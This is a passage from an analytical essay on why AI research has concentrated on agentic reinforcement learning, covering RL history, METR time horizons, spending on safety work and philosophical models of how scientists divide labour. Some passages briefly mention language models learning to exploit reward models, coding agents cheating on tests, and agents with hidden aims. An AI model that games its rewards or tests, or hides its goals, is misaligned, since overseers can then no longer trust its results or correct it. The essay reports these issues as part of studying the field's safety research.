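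The field has already abandoned agents once, quite quickly, when something else worked better. In 2018, only a minority at OpenAI worked on language modelling, much like the stubborn minorities that Kitcher wanted science to keep.

RL survived in a supporting role. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. About 900 such comparisons were enough. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict people's choices by giving each clip a score $r$, so that the chance of somebody preferring $a$ to $b$ was

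$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The robot then trained on those scores. In early 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT, which was trained similarly, came out that November.

The experiment showed that a little RL could make a model much more useful. For the largest model, the RL stage took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Developers had a reason to use so little RL. A reward model only imitates human raters, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to give answers that the reward model overrates.

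### Why checkable answers changed the economics

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying examination for the American mathematics olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. Every answer on that examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis notes in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that o1 improved most over GPT-4o in subjects where answers can be verified.

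OpenAI kept its training method private, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that worked, together with its model R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL, with no training on human-written solutions in between. It earned reward for a correct final answer in the right format. Its score on the same examination rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training.

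DeepSeek's method is simple enough to work through. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$. Training then strengthens or weakens each answer according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which pretraining provides. In the 20-step task that the random agent failed, a model with a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly at each step finishes 12 per cent of its attempts.

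RL is still an inefficient way to learn, as criticized in the Oxford Martin piece. In pretraining, a model can learn from every word, while a pass or fail in RL gives it at most one bit of information, even after hours of work. Checkable tasks make RL practical despite this inefficiency, because a developer can run many attempts at once without paying people to grade them. Checks based on mathematical answers or test suites are also harder to game than a reward model, although the cheating rates for coding agents show that it is still possible.

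During 2025, developers extended the method from single answers to long sequences of actions. OpenAI's first Codex agent, released in May, was a version of o3 trained by RL on real programming tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, o3 was good at working out where a photograph was taken because it could zoom in, reason about the image, run calculations and reason again, although nobody had trained it specifically for that task. By January 2026, the leading laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling up RL, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

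This history doesn't fit a bandit model that treats research approaches as separate slot machines, because progress on one approach changed the value of another. RL agents for general computer use were a poor option in 2016 and a very good one by 2025, mostly because of progress on language models, a rival approach that the agents' supporters had not been working on. A low estimate of some safer alternative could become outdated in the same way, but it could just as well stay low, since better language models won't necessarily remove whatever is holding the alternative back.

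### How large the gains have been

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The calculation amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not how long the model can work on its own, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks that they complete.

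In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also found that on coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

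The exact time horizon is less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the previous set of tasks, had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected one result from that set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added harder tasks partly because the old ones could no longer distinguish between the best models.

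RL may explain some of this acceleration, and the timing fits. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, but saw no very large jump when developers scaled up RL. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, provides better evidence. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can grade answers automatically. Progress had not sped up in the same way on a fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, and recent RL had not concentrated on that kind of work. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure, which weakens the comparison.

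A rival explanation for recent AI gains is that models now do more computing each time they answer. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the gains to this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* partly concedes the point, since if a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often costs less than more RL. But RL also makes some tasks possible that extra thinking alone could not solve, and there is little public data on how RL's benefits grow with compute. The two explanations are hard to separate because models learned to use long reasoning well through RL.

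Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. The reasoning is that a developer can raise RL from 1 to 10 per cent of its budget without buying many more chips, but one already spending half its budget on RL can at most double that before it needs more chips. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

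Agents do less well on tasks for which nobody can write a quick check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

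*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also found a gap between horizons extrapolated from METR's results and figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But the work being compared is different, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while an employee's request may depend on months of earlier conversations. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read 27 hours as more than three days of an employee's ordinary work, but they don't show that the progress on checkable tasks is an illusion.

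These gains give some support to the least troubling explanation for the field's concentration on agentic RL, that researchers followed the results. No other method has produced comparable gains in software since 2024. But agentic RL has had enormous backing and the alternatives very little, so the comparison can't show what the alternatives would have achieved with more.

### Counting compute and money

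A developer's compute budget shows its priorities better than its press releases, but few developers publish one. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's RL training at $294,000, about 5 per cent of its stated cost of training the base model. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. By the end of that year DeepSeek said that it had spent the equivalent of more than 10 per cent of V3.2's pretraining cost on later training. The highest published share comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute on this stage than on pretraining the base. The post concludes that the same is now true across the frontier laboratories, but one specialised coding model is not enough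 evidence for that.

These shares are hard to compare, partly because a count of arithmetic operations understates the cost of RL. During RL, a chip spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses it less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation in RL costs about twice as much as one in pretraining. Shares for a single model also leave out failed experiments and don't account for the fact that one pretrained base may serve several later models. Nor do they separate agentic RL from single-step RL.

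Spending on RL environments is a more direct measure of effort on agentic RL. An environment might be a working copy of an online shop or a company's code, with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the agent has completed them. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though the actual sum may have been quite different. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers including DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL. Pretraining needs fewer outside contractors because so much of its text comes from the web, so a supplier's orders will exaggerate RL's share of total training effort. Purchase figures also leave out the environments that laboratories build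 themselves.

### Counting safety research

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend on how safety is defined. Using a broad definition, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2 per cent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Safety's share of funding appears smaller. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts worldwide funding for AI safety at under 1 per cent of the equity that frontier companies raise each year, and at a ratio of about 1 to 500 once the cost of building data centres is included. Much of that larger sum pays for chips that serve customers, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many researchers work on each side.

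Little of the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 was about safer alternatives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 of the companies' safety papers from that period by topic. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for 24 per cent. Two papers, or 3 per cent, were on "safety by design", which covers new ways of building systems that are safe in themselves.

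Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of work in reputation, regulation and more useful products. They concluded that neither safety by design nor model organisms (small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) was likely to become much more attractive to companies. The forecast for model organisms already looks doubtful, because the OpenAI and Apollo Research team that studied o3 trained models of roughly this kind to check its method. The count of papers ends before o1's release, leaves out work the companies did not publish as papers, and puts each paper in a single category even when several would fit.

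Staff numbers are more recent. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time staff work on many of the field's research programmes, which it calls agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Relation to agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models by training on their outputs | Over 500 | Makes mainstream models behave better |
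| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 | Mostly the same |
| RL safety | 20–70 | Changes how RL sets or learns rewards |
| Mild optimisation, including MONA | 10–50 | Changes what RL maximises |
| Emergent misalignment: how narrow bad training spreads | 10–50 | Studies failures of mainstream models |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation: weaker models supervising stronger ones | 2–20 | Helps people supervise mainstream models |

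Even with such wide ranges, most of these people clearly work on making the dominant approach safer. One assumption behind iterative alignment, according to Arb's summary, is that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. The staff are well placed if that is true, but if critics of agentic RL are right, several hundred people are relying on the same false assumption, and adding more of them would do little to hedge against that.

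Arb Research acknowledges the weaknesses of these figures. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and described the figure of over 500 as true "in some sense". One person can appear under several agendas, so summing the column would count some people twice. According to its *Methodology* page, the review mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. That is an important gap here, because people may work on a new way of building AI for years without producing such a paper. The review also leaves out general work on capabilities, where most of the people building agents would be counted.

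### Laboratories with other bets

Several well-known researchers have recently founded laboratories because they think the mainstream approach is missing something. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and the RL pioneer Richard Sutton argued that imitating human data would not take AI much further, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For example, an agent helping someone get fit might be rewarded according to the person's heart rate and sleep.

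Silver and Sutton's plan is a real alternative to language models as a route to capability, and in some ways a return to the field's approach in 2017. It would not necessarily be safer. It relies more heavily than current methods on rewarded outcomes, over longer periods, which is what critics of agentic RL object to. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the plan had an unsolved alignment problem, because nobody knows how to choose rewards that make a powerful agent care about people as well as the measurement being rewarded. The approach might be less hazardous in one respect, since an agent that never imitated people would not pick up human drives from text, though it could still learn some of them from its rewards.

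Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with the aim of building a safe superintelligent system before selling anything. In a November 2025 interview, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that today's models generalise much worse than people do. He did not explain his company's method in any detail, so despite the company's name, outsiders can't tell whether the method is safer or riskier than the mainstream approach.

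Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, left in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. LeCun thinks that predicting words is a poor way to learn how the world works, and prefers networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next. In a design that LeCun published in 2022, such a network acts as a world model, and the system plans by searching for the actions with the lowest total cost:

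$$\min_{a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the world model's prediction of the next state and $C$ is a cost that includes the task and any safety limits. LeCun argues that this makes the system easier to control, because engineers write some of the costs themselves and training can't change them. But the system would still be an agent that pursues goals. Its safety would depend on the costs covering every serious harm and on the world model predicting those harms, much as a proof in guaranteed safe AI depends on its specification and world model. It may well be better to have the difficulty there than inside a network nobody can read, but the hazard is different and not obviously smaller.

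Some technical variety has little effect on hazard. Arb Research credits ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, with impressive work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing one word at a time. A developer could train either kind of model on the outcomes of long tasks, and the same worries about hidden aims would apply to both. Counting architectures or companies would therefore overstate how well the field is hedged. Hazard depends more on whether training rewards a system for its effects on the world, over how long a period, and on who can inspect the goals it ends up with.

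By those standards LawZero is the clearest exception among the new organisations, because its technical bet, a predictor that learns without any reward for its effects, is also its safety claim. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’* puts LawZero's initial donations at nearly $30 million, from backers including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By April 2025, two months before LawZero's launch, Safe Superintelligence had reportedly raised about $3 billion.

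## How competition for credit spreads researchers across methods

Perhaps so few people work on alternatives like LawZero's because researchers have judged the odds correctly and divided themselves accordingly. Kitcher makes this idea precise with a mathematical model of his story about chemists with two methods. The model shows how a community would split if everybody knew how promising each method was and cared only about winning the credit, and how much worse that split would be than the best one.

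### The best split and the selfish one

Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method succeeds as a function of how many people work on it. In the simpler version of the model, the first few people help the most:

$$P_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

Here $p_i$ is the method's ceiling, meaning its chance of success with unlimited staff, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people bring it close to that ceiling. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes the two methods can't both succeed. If $n$ of the $N$ researchers work on method I, the community's chance of success is then $P_1(n) + P_2(N-n)$.

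The community optimum is the division that makes this sum as large as possible. At the optimum, moving one person either way gains nothing, so the last person on each method must be adding the same amount:

$$p_1 k e^{-kn} = p_2 k e^{-k(N-n)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

The better method should get half the community plus $\ln(p_1/p_2)/2k$ people. This extra number doesn't depend on the community's size, $N$, so a growing field should send half of its newcomers to the weaker method. Everyone should work on the better method only if the field is very small, a method's prospects improve very slowly as people join, or one method is much more promising than the other.

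Now suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. Someone on method I expects a share $P_1(n)/n$ of the prize. Researchers move to whichever method offers them more, and they stop when the two shares are about equal:

$$\frac{P_1(n)}{n} \approx \frac{P_2(N-n)}{N-n}$$

This is the credit equilibrium, the division at which nobody could raise their expected share by switching. If both methods are near their ceilings, about $p_1N/(p_1+p_2)$ people work on method I, so researchers spread out in proportion to each method's promise. Kitcher drew on the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. When one sex is rare, its members have more offspring on average, which favours parents who produce more of that sex.

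The table shows how 100 researchers divide between method I, which has a ceiling of 0.6, and method II, which has a ceiling of 0.3. Each cell gives the number of researchers on each method and the community's chance of success.

| | Everyone on method I | Credit equilibrium | Community optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response, $k = 0.1$ | 100/0: 0.600 | 68/32: 0.887 | 53/47: 0.894 |
| Slow response, $k = 0.02$ | 100/0: 0.519 | 91/9: 0.552 | 67/33: 0.588 |

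Competition for the prize gets the community 98 per cent of the improvement a perfect planner could achieve when the methods respond quickly, but only about half when they respond slowly.

In both rows, competition puts too many people on the better method, because researchers choose a method by their own expected share of the prize, while a planner would consider how much each person adds to the community's chance of success. In the top row, the 68th person on method I raises that chance by only 0.00007, whereas a 33rd person on method II would have raised it by 0.0012. The 68th person still expects 0.0088 of the prize, but nearly all of that comes out of colleagues' shares, much as an extra boat on a crowded fishing ground mostly catches fish that other boats would have caught.

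The result in the slow case is also sensitive to method II's ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.25 instead of 0.30, the first person to try method II would expect 0.0050 of the prize, compared with 0.0052 for staying with the other method. Nobody would try it, although the best split would still have 28 people working on it. Competition for credit can therefore leave a method with no researchers even if everyone knows the odds and the method is nearly half as promising as the alternative.

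Kitcher gets a similar result for theories if scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the theory that won. The chemists of 1787 would have split about 51 to 49 in favour of phlogiston on the morning of Lavoisier's experiment and about 51 to 49 against it afterwards, instead of all changing sides at once. Kitcher mentions other motives that might have the same effect, including national loyalty, perseverance and reluctance to abandon years of work.

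### When one deserter is not enough

The first person on a method may achieve very little alone. Kitcher's other return function starts slowly, speeds up once enough people have joined, and levels off:

$$P_i(n) = p_i\,\frac{3n^2 - 2n^3/(kN)}{k^2N^2} \quad \text{for } n < kN$$

In this version, a method does as well as it can once a fraction $k$ of the community, or $kN$ people, works on it.

If the same 100 researchers face the same ceilings but each method needs 30 people, any split with at least 30 on each side gives the community a 0.9 chance of success, the highest possible. One such split, 67 to 33, is also a credit equilibrium, so a community that reached it would stay there. But if everyone starts on method I, each person expects 0.006 of the prize, while someone who switched alone to method II would expect about 0.001. Nobody switches, so the chance of success stays at 0.6.

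If eight people move together, each expects 0.0066, slightly more than before. Seven people moving together would be slightly worse off than if they had all stayed. Once eight have moved, a ninth can expect 0.0072 by following them and 0.0065 by staying, and others have reason to join until the split reaches 67 to 33. In this example, a third of the community's possible success depends on whether eight people can move together.

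Kitcher suggests that laboratories solve this problem. When a laboratory's director switches methods, the graduate students switch too, so a community with some "local autocracy" can escape a bad split that independent individuals could not. The founders of AI laboratories do something similar when they recruit a team for an unpopular approach, and LawZero may be large enough to make such a move. Other researchers did follow the small group working on language models at OpenAI in 2018, but more because of its results than because of a calculation about their share of the credit.

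According to Kitcher, large communities get stuck on a popular method more easily than small ones. This result assumes that the number of people a method needs is a fixed fraction of the community, so a method that needs 30 people in a field of 100 needs 300 in a field of 1,000. If the method instead needs 30 people regardless of the field's size, large communities get stuck less easily, because the popular method's prize is divided among more people as the field grows. With the numbers above, a single researcher gains by leaving the popular method once the field has 614 members.

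The right assumption for AI depends on what the alternative has to achieve. Showing that a new training method works on a small scale probably takes about as many people in a large field as in a small one. Catching up with the best agents takes more people and computing power when others are doing more to improve those agents. The growth of the AI field may therefore have made alternatives easier to start but harder to make competitive.

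The same return function can also justify concentration. If a method needs the whole community or more to reach its ceiling, the community does best by putting everyone on the more promising method. Several companies separately train frontier AI systems, so the field can evidently afford more than one attempt. This weakens one argument a defender of the present division of effort could make, that frontier AI calls for concentration because training one leading system already takes an enormous budget.

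### Why only the first discovery counts

Kitcher's prize has one winner, and in real science those who come second often do get little credit. The philosopher Michael Strevens tried to explain why in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of giving all or most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. Under this rule, credit depends on what a scientist achieves, not on effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

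Rewarding effort or talent instead would give researchers no reason to care whether a method is promising or overcrowded. Strevens also considers a scheme he calls Marge, in which each researcher's reward is proportional to how much they raise their project's chance of success. If every project's success is valuable in its own right, Marge works very well. Researchers keep switching projects until the last person on each one adds the same amount to its chance of success, which is the condition for the optimum in Kitcher's model.

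But often a second success is worth little. Once one team has found the structure of a molecule, another team that finds the same structure adds mainly reassurance. If two methods can both succeed, and do so independently, the community's chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - P_1)(1 - P_2)$$

A person who raises $P_1$ by a small $\Delta$ now raises the community's chance of success by $\Delta(1 - P_2)$, because the extra work on method I matters only if method II fails. Likewise, extra work on method II matters only if method I fails. Method I fails less often, so more of the work on method II is redundant, and the optimum shifts towards method I. In the quick-response example, the optimal number of people on method I rises from 53 to 56. Marge doesn't make this adjustment, because it rewards people for raising their own project's chance of success regardless of how the other project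 does.

The priority rule gives no credit for a redundant success, so it also moves people towards the better method. Strevens concludes that the rule is especially good at allocating researchers when successes after the first bring little extra benefit. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the rule as giving researchers competing incentives. They want a project that is likely to succeed but also want to be first, which is easier where fewer people are working.

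The strength of that second pull depends on how much the losers of a race lose. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in structural biology, the field of Kitcher's example. Researchers in the field deposit each protein structure in a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears. This allowed Hill and Stein to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work.

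The losing papers got 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or 44 per cent of the combined total. They were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Credit in this field is far from winner-takes-all, so researchers lose less by joining a crowded method than Kitcher's lottery implies, and competition should spread them out less.

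Researchers act on what they expect to lose. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the respondents predicted that coming second would reduce a paper's citations by 59 per cent. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. Scientists who overestimate the danger this much may avoid crowded problems more than the actual rewards justify. The effect on their choice of method is less certain, because these were races to solve the structure of the same protein, and a scientist can avoid a crowded protein without changing method.

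In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens starts from the view that the priority rule normally directs researchers away from fashionable ideas that already have too many followers, then investigates how it might fail to do so.

### Researchers who see only their neighbours

So far everyone in the model has known how many people work on each method. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when scientists lack this knowledge. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a square of 35 by 35 units whose opposite edges join. Distance on the square represents how readily two people communicate, and each scientist sees only the choices of those within a certain radius.

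In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, scientists chose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. Under the Marge scheme, each scientist in turn counted the people they could see on each project, worked out where one more person would add the most, and moved there. Muldoon and Weisberg repeated this process ten times so that the division of scientists could settle.

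When everyone could see everyone else, the division matched what Strevens's model predicts for a large community, with most people on the harder project because the easier one already had enough. When people could see no farther than 12 units, a majority worked on the easier project. When they could see less than 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Muldoon and Weisberg give a project with $N$ people the success probability

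$$P = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-rN}}$$

where $K$ is the maximum and $r$ is how easy the project is. (As printed, this gives a project with no staff half its maximum chance, which is strange, but the scientists respond only to how much one more person would add.) Take $r = 0.03$ for the easier project and $0.02$ for the harder one, values from one of their later runs. If 250 people work on each, a newcomer adds eight times as much to the harder project as to the easier one. A scientist with a radius of 7 units sees only about 60 colleagues. If 30 of them are on each project, the easier one looks better by about a third. Everyone reasons this way, and they all crowd into a project that is already full.

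Muldoon and Weisberg then let scientists see the whole community but disagree about how easy each project was. Even when their beliefs were right on average, between 1 and 7 per cent of them ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12 per cent did when one project was much easier than the other. With 500 scientists, too many always worked on the easier project, while with only 50, too many worked on the harder one. When scientists saw very few colleagues, disagreement could partly make up for it, because some wrongly thought the hard project was easy and went to work on it.

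They also doubt that methods have objective odds of success that people could know. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain burning, so its real chance was zero, and a figure such as 0.25 could only be someone's estimate. Scientists with different experience will make different estimates, especially about a new approach with no record. Kitcher had defended the assumption as an ordinary idealisation, in which an exact number stands in for a rough sense that a method is overcrowded. But in the simulations, small changes to what people know can reverse the result, so the idealisation can matter a great deal. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real science, because the radius at which the harder project empties depends on how densely the scientists are packed, and nobody has matched that density to an actual field.

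Everyone in the field can see that agentic RL is crowded, but counts of the people working on alternatives are very rough, and companies keep much of their research private. An engineer at a large laboratory may also see only two or three colleagues working on each unsolved problem with agents. Like the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's model, the engineer could then overestimate their own contribution, because thousands of people elsewhere might be working on the same problems.

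### Who hears about a discovery

Credit also has to reach the right person. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue that prestige usually builds up as people separately credit whoever they first hear of. They object that Strevens treats it as something a whole community awards to the winner. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof by John von Neumann about quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when more physicists had reason to care, and became known for it.

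Rubin and Schneider model this with a network of 100 scientists in which newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links. Two scientists make the same discovery independently. The others hear about it one at a time, and each credits the discoverer whose news reaches them by the shortest route through the network. If two-thirds of the community credit the same person, that person gets the prestige. The oldest members usually win because they have the most links.

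Hill and Stein's data also suggest this. When a high-reputation laboratory beat a little-known one to a structure, it got 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but when the little-known laboratory won, it got 46 per cent, less than the laboratory it had beaten.

To find out how this affects the choice between research programmes, Rubin and Schneider gave one programme a success probability of $n/(n+10)$ and the other $m/(m+50)$, where $n + m = 100$. The probability that both fail is

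$$\frac{10}{n+10} \cdot \frac{50}{150-n}$$

which is smallest when $n = 70$. The simulation started at this optimum. Each new scientist then considered both the chance of a discovery and how often people from their own social group had recently won the credit in each programme. In the runs reported, one group was historically underrepresented and made up 10 per cent of the population. The community moved away from 70/30 quickly, even when people had no preference for linking to their own group.

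This weakens Strevens's case for the priority rule, but it doesn't by itself explain concentration. Rubin and Schneider measure how far the community moves from the optimum and report no general direction. They point out that less established scientists might prefer a weaker programme if they have a better chance of recognition there, which could leave too many people on it. In AI, a young researcher with no hope of standing out among the thousands who work on agents might choose an alternative. Another might avoid the alternative because few influential people would hear about the result, though that concern matters less for a project with a founder as well known as Bengio.

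### The prize in AI

If Kitcher's simpler model described AI, the field would be less concentrated than it is. With quick returns, a method's share of researchers is roughly proportional to its promise, so a method with 1 per cent of the people should have about a hundredth of the leading method's chance of success. The available counts suggest that safer alternatives have a very small share. Researchers may think the odds are that bad, but the model can also produce so small a share if the alternative needs a critical mass that nobody has reached, or if it offers a smaller prize.

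Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. Capability results come fairly close to meeting this assumption, since an agent either completes a task or fails, and other people can repeat the test. Safety results are harder to recognise. Nobody can yet confirm by testing that a capable system has no hidden aims, so a team that built such a system might get credit for its capability but little for its safety. If the system was also somewhat less capable than the best agents, the team could achieve its goal and still get only part of the credit.

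The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose success with method II earns a fraction $v$ of the credit that success with method I earns. The equilibrium condition becomes

$$\frac{P_1(n)}{n} \approx v\,\frac{P_2(N-n)}{N-n}$$

In the quick-response example, method II has 32 people when $v = 1$, 17 when $v = 0.5$, and none once $v$ falls below about 0.21. In the slow-response example, it has none below 0.87, so a discount of about an eighth is enough to make everyone leave. The discount doesn't change the community optimum in either example, because it affects only what researchers receive, not each method's chance of success.

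The remedy depends on why few researchers work on safety. If the field only lacks critical mass, one well-supported group could be enough, because others would gain by following it. But if safety results earn less credit than other results, researchers who moved into safety would keep returning to other work until that changed.

Kitcher also assumes that the prize's size is fixed in advance, which is doubtful when researchers are choosing between whole paradigms. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that scientists compete for a prize only if they share a standard that defines which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Scientists who share a standard compete for each discovery, but they all benefit when more people adopt the standard, because a larger audience makes each discovery worth more. De Langhe and Greiff compare standards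 to computer operating systems, which become more useful as more people write software for them.

In Kitcher's terms, suppose the prize for each method is proportional to the number of people using it. Each person's expected credit is then proportional to

$$n \cdot \frac{P_i(n)}{n} = P_i(n)$$

The division by $n$ that pushed people away from a crowded method has cancelled out. Since $P_i(n)$ rises with $n$, a crowd now makes a method more attractive, so everyone moves to method I and the previously stable 68/32 split collapses. Real prizes probably grow more slowly than $n$, and researchers within a paradigm still compete as strongly as before. Competition among researchers who train agents, for example, encourages them to try different algorithms, environments and graders, but it needn't push any of them towards a different paradigm.

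Strevens's defence of the priority rule is weaker in AI because it applies only when a second success adds little. A safer system could be very valuable even if it arrived a year after an equally capable agent, because the agent may endanger people outside the field. Under the priority rule, the safer system's developers would still get little credit for coming second. Coming second is less of a disadvantage commercially, since several companies already earn money from similar agents. But this also lets a company do well by using the same method as its competitors, which weakens the pressure that is supposed to spread researchers across methods.

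The least realistic assumption in Kitcher's model is that everyone knows each method's odds of success. Researchers can estimate the odds fairly well for agentic RL but are close to guessing for the alternatives. Their estimates also change, as they did for agents once good language models existed. In Kitcher's model, a chemist has nothing to learn about the two methods by trying them.

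## How shared results can end the search too early

Researchers who don't know how likely a method is to succeed have to estimate the odds from one another's results, and a good method can produce poor results by chance. If everyone reads the same unlucky result, they may all give up on a good method at the same time.

Suppose an established method works 50 per cent of the time. A new one works 60 per cent of the time, though nobody knows this yet, and somebody tries it ten times. The chance of four or fewer successes is

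$$\sum_{s=0}^{4}\binom{10}{s}\,0.6^{s}\,0.4^{10-s} \approx 0.166$$

If everyone relies only on this one result, the whole field has about a one in six chance of abandoning the better method. If five groups instead each run ten trials and see only their own results, the chance that all five get four or fewer successes is $0.166^5$, or about 0.0001.

This comparison overstates the benefit of keeping results separate, because the separate groups run five times as many trials between them. If they pooled their fifty trials, they would abandon the new method after 24 or fewer successes, an outcome with a probability of about 0.057. The extra trials therefore reduce the risk from 0.166 to 0.057, and keeping the results separate reduces it further to 0.0001.

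Each isolated group has a 16.6 per cent chance of abandoning the better method, compared with 5.7 per cent if the groups pool their results. But isolated groups are very unlikely to all abandon it. Those that keep using it produce more evidence, which can bring the others back if they hear about it.

### Zollman's networks

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studied this danger with a bandit model borrowed from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, every scientist chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is either better or worse. Each scientist assigns a probability to the new method being better, and uses the new method only if that probability is above one half. They update this probability by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours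 in a network.

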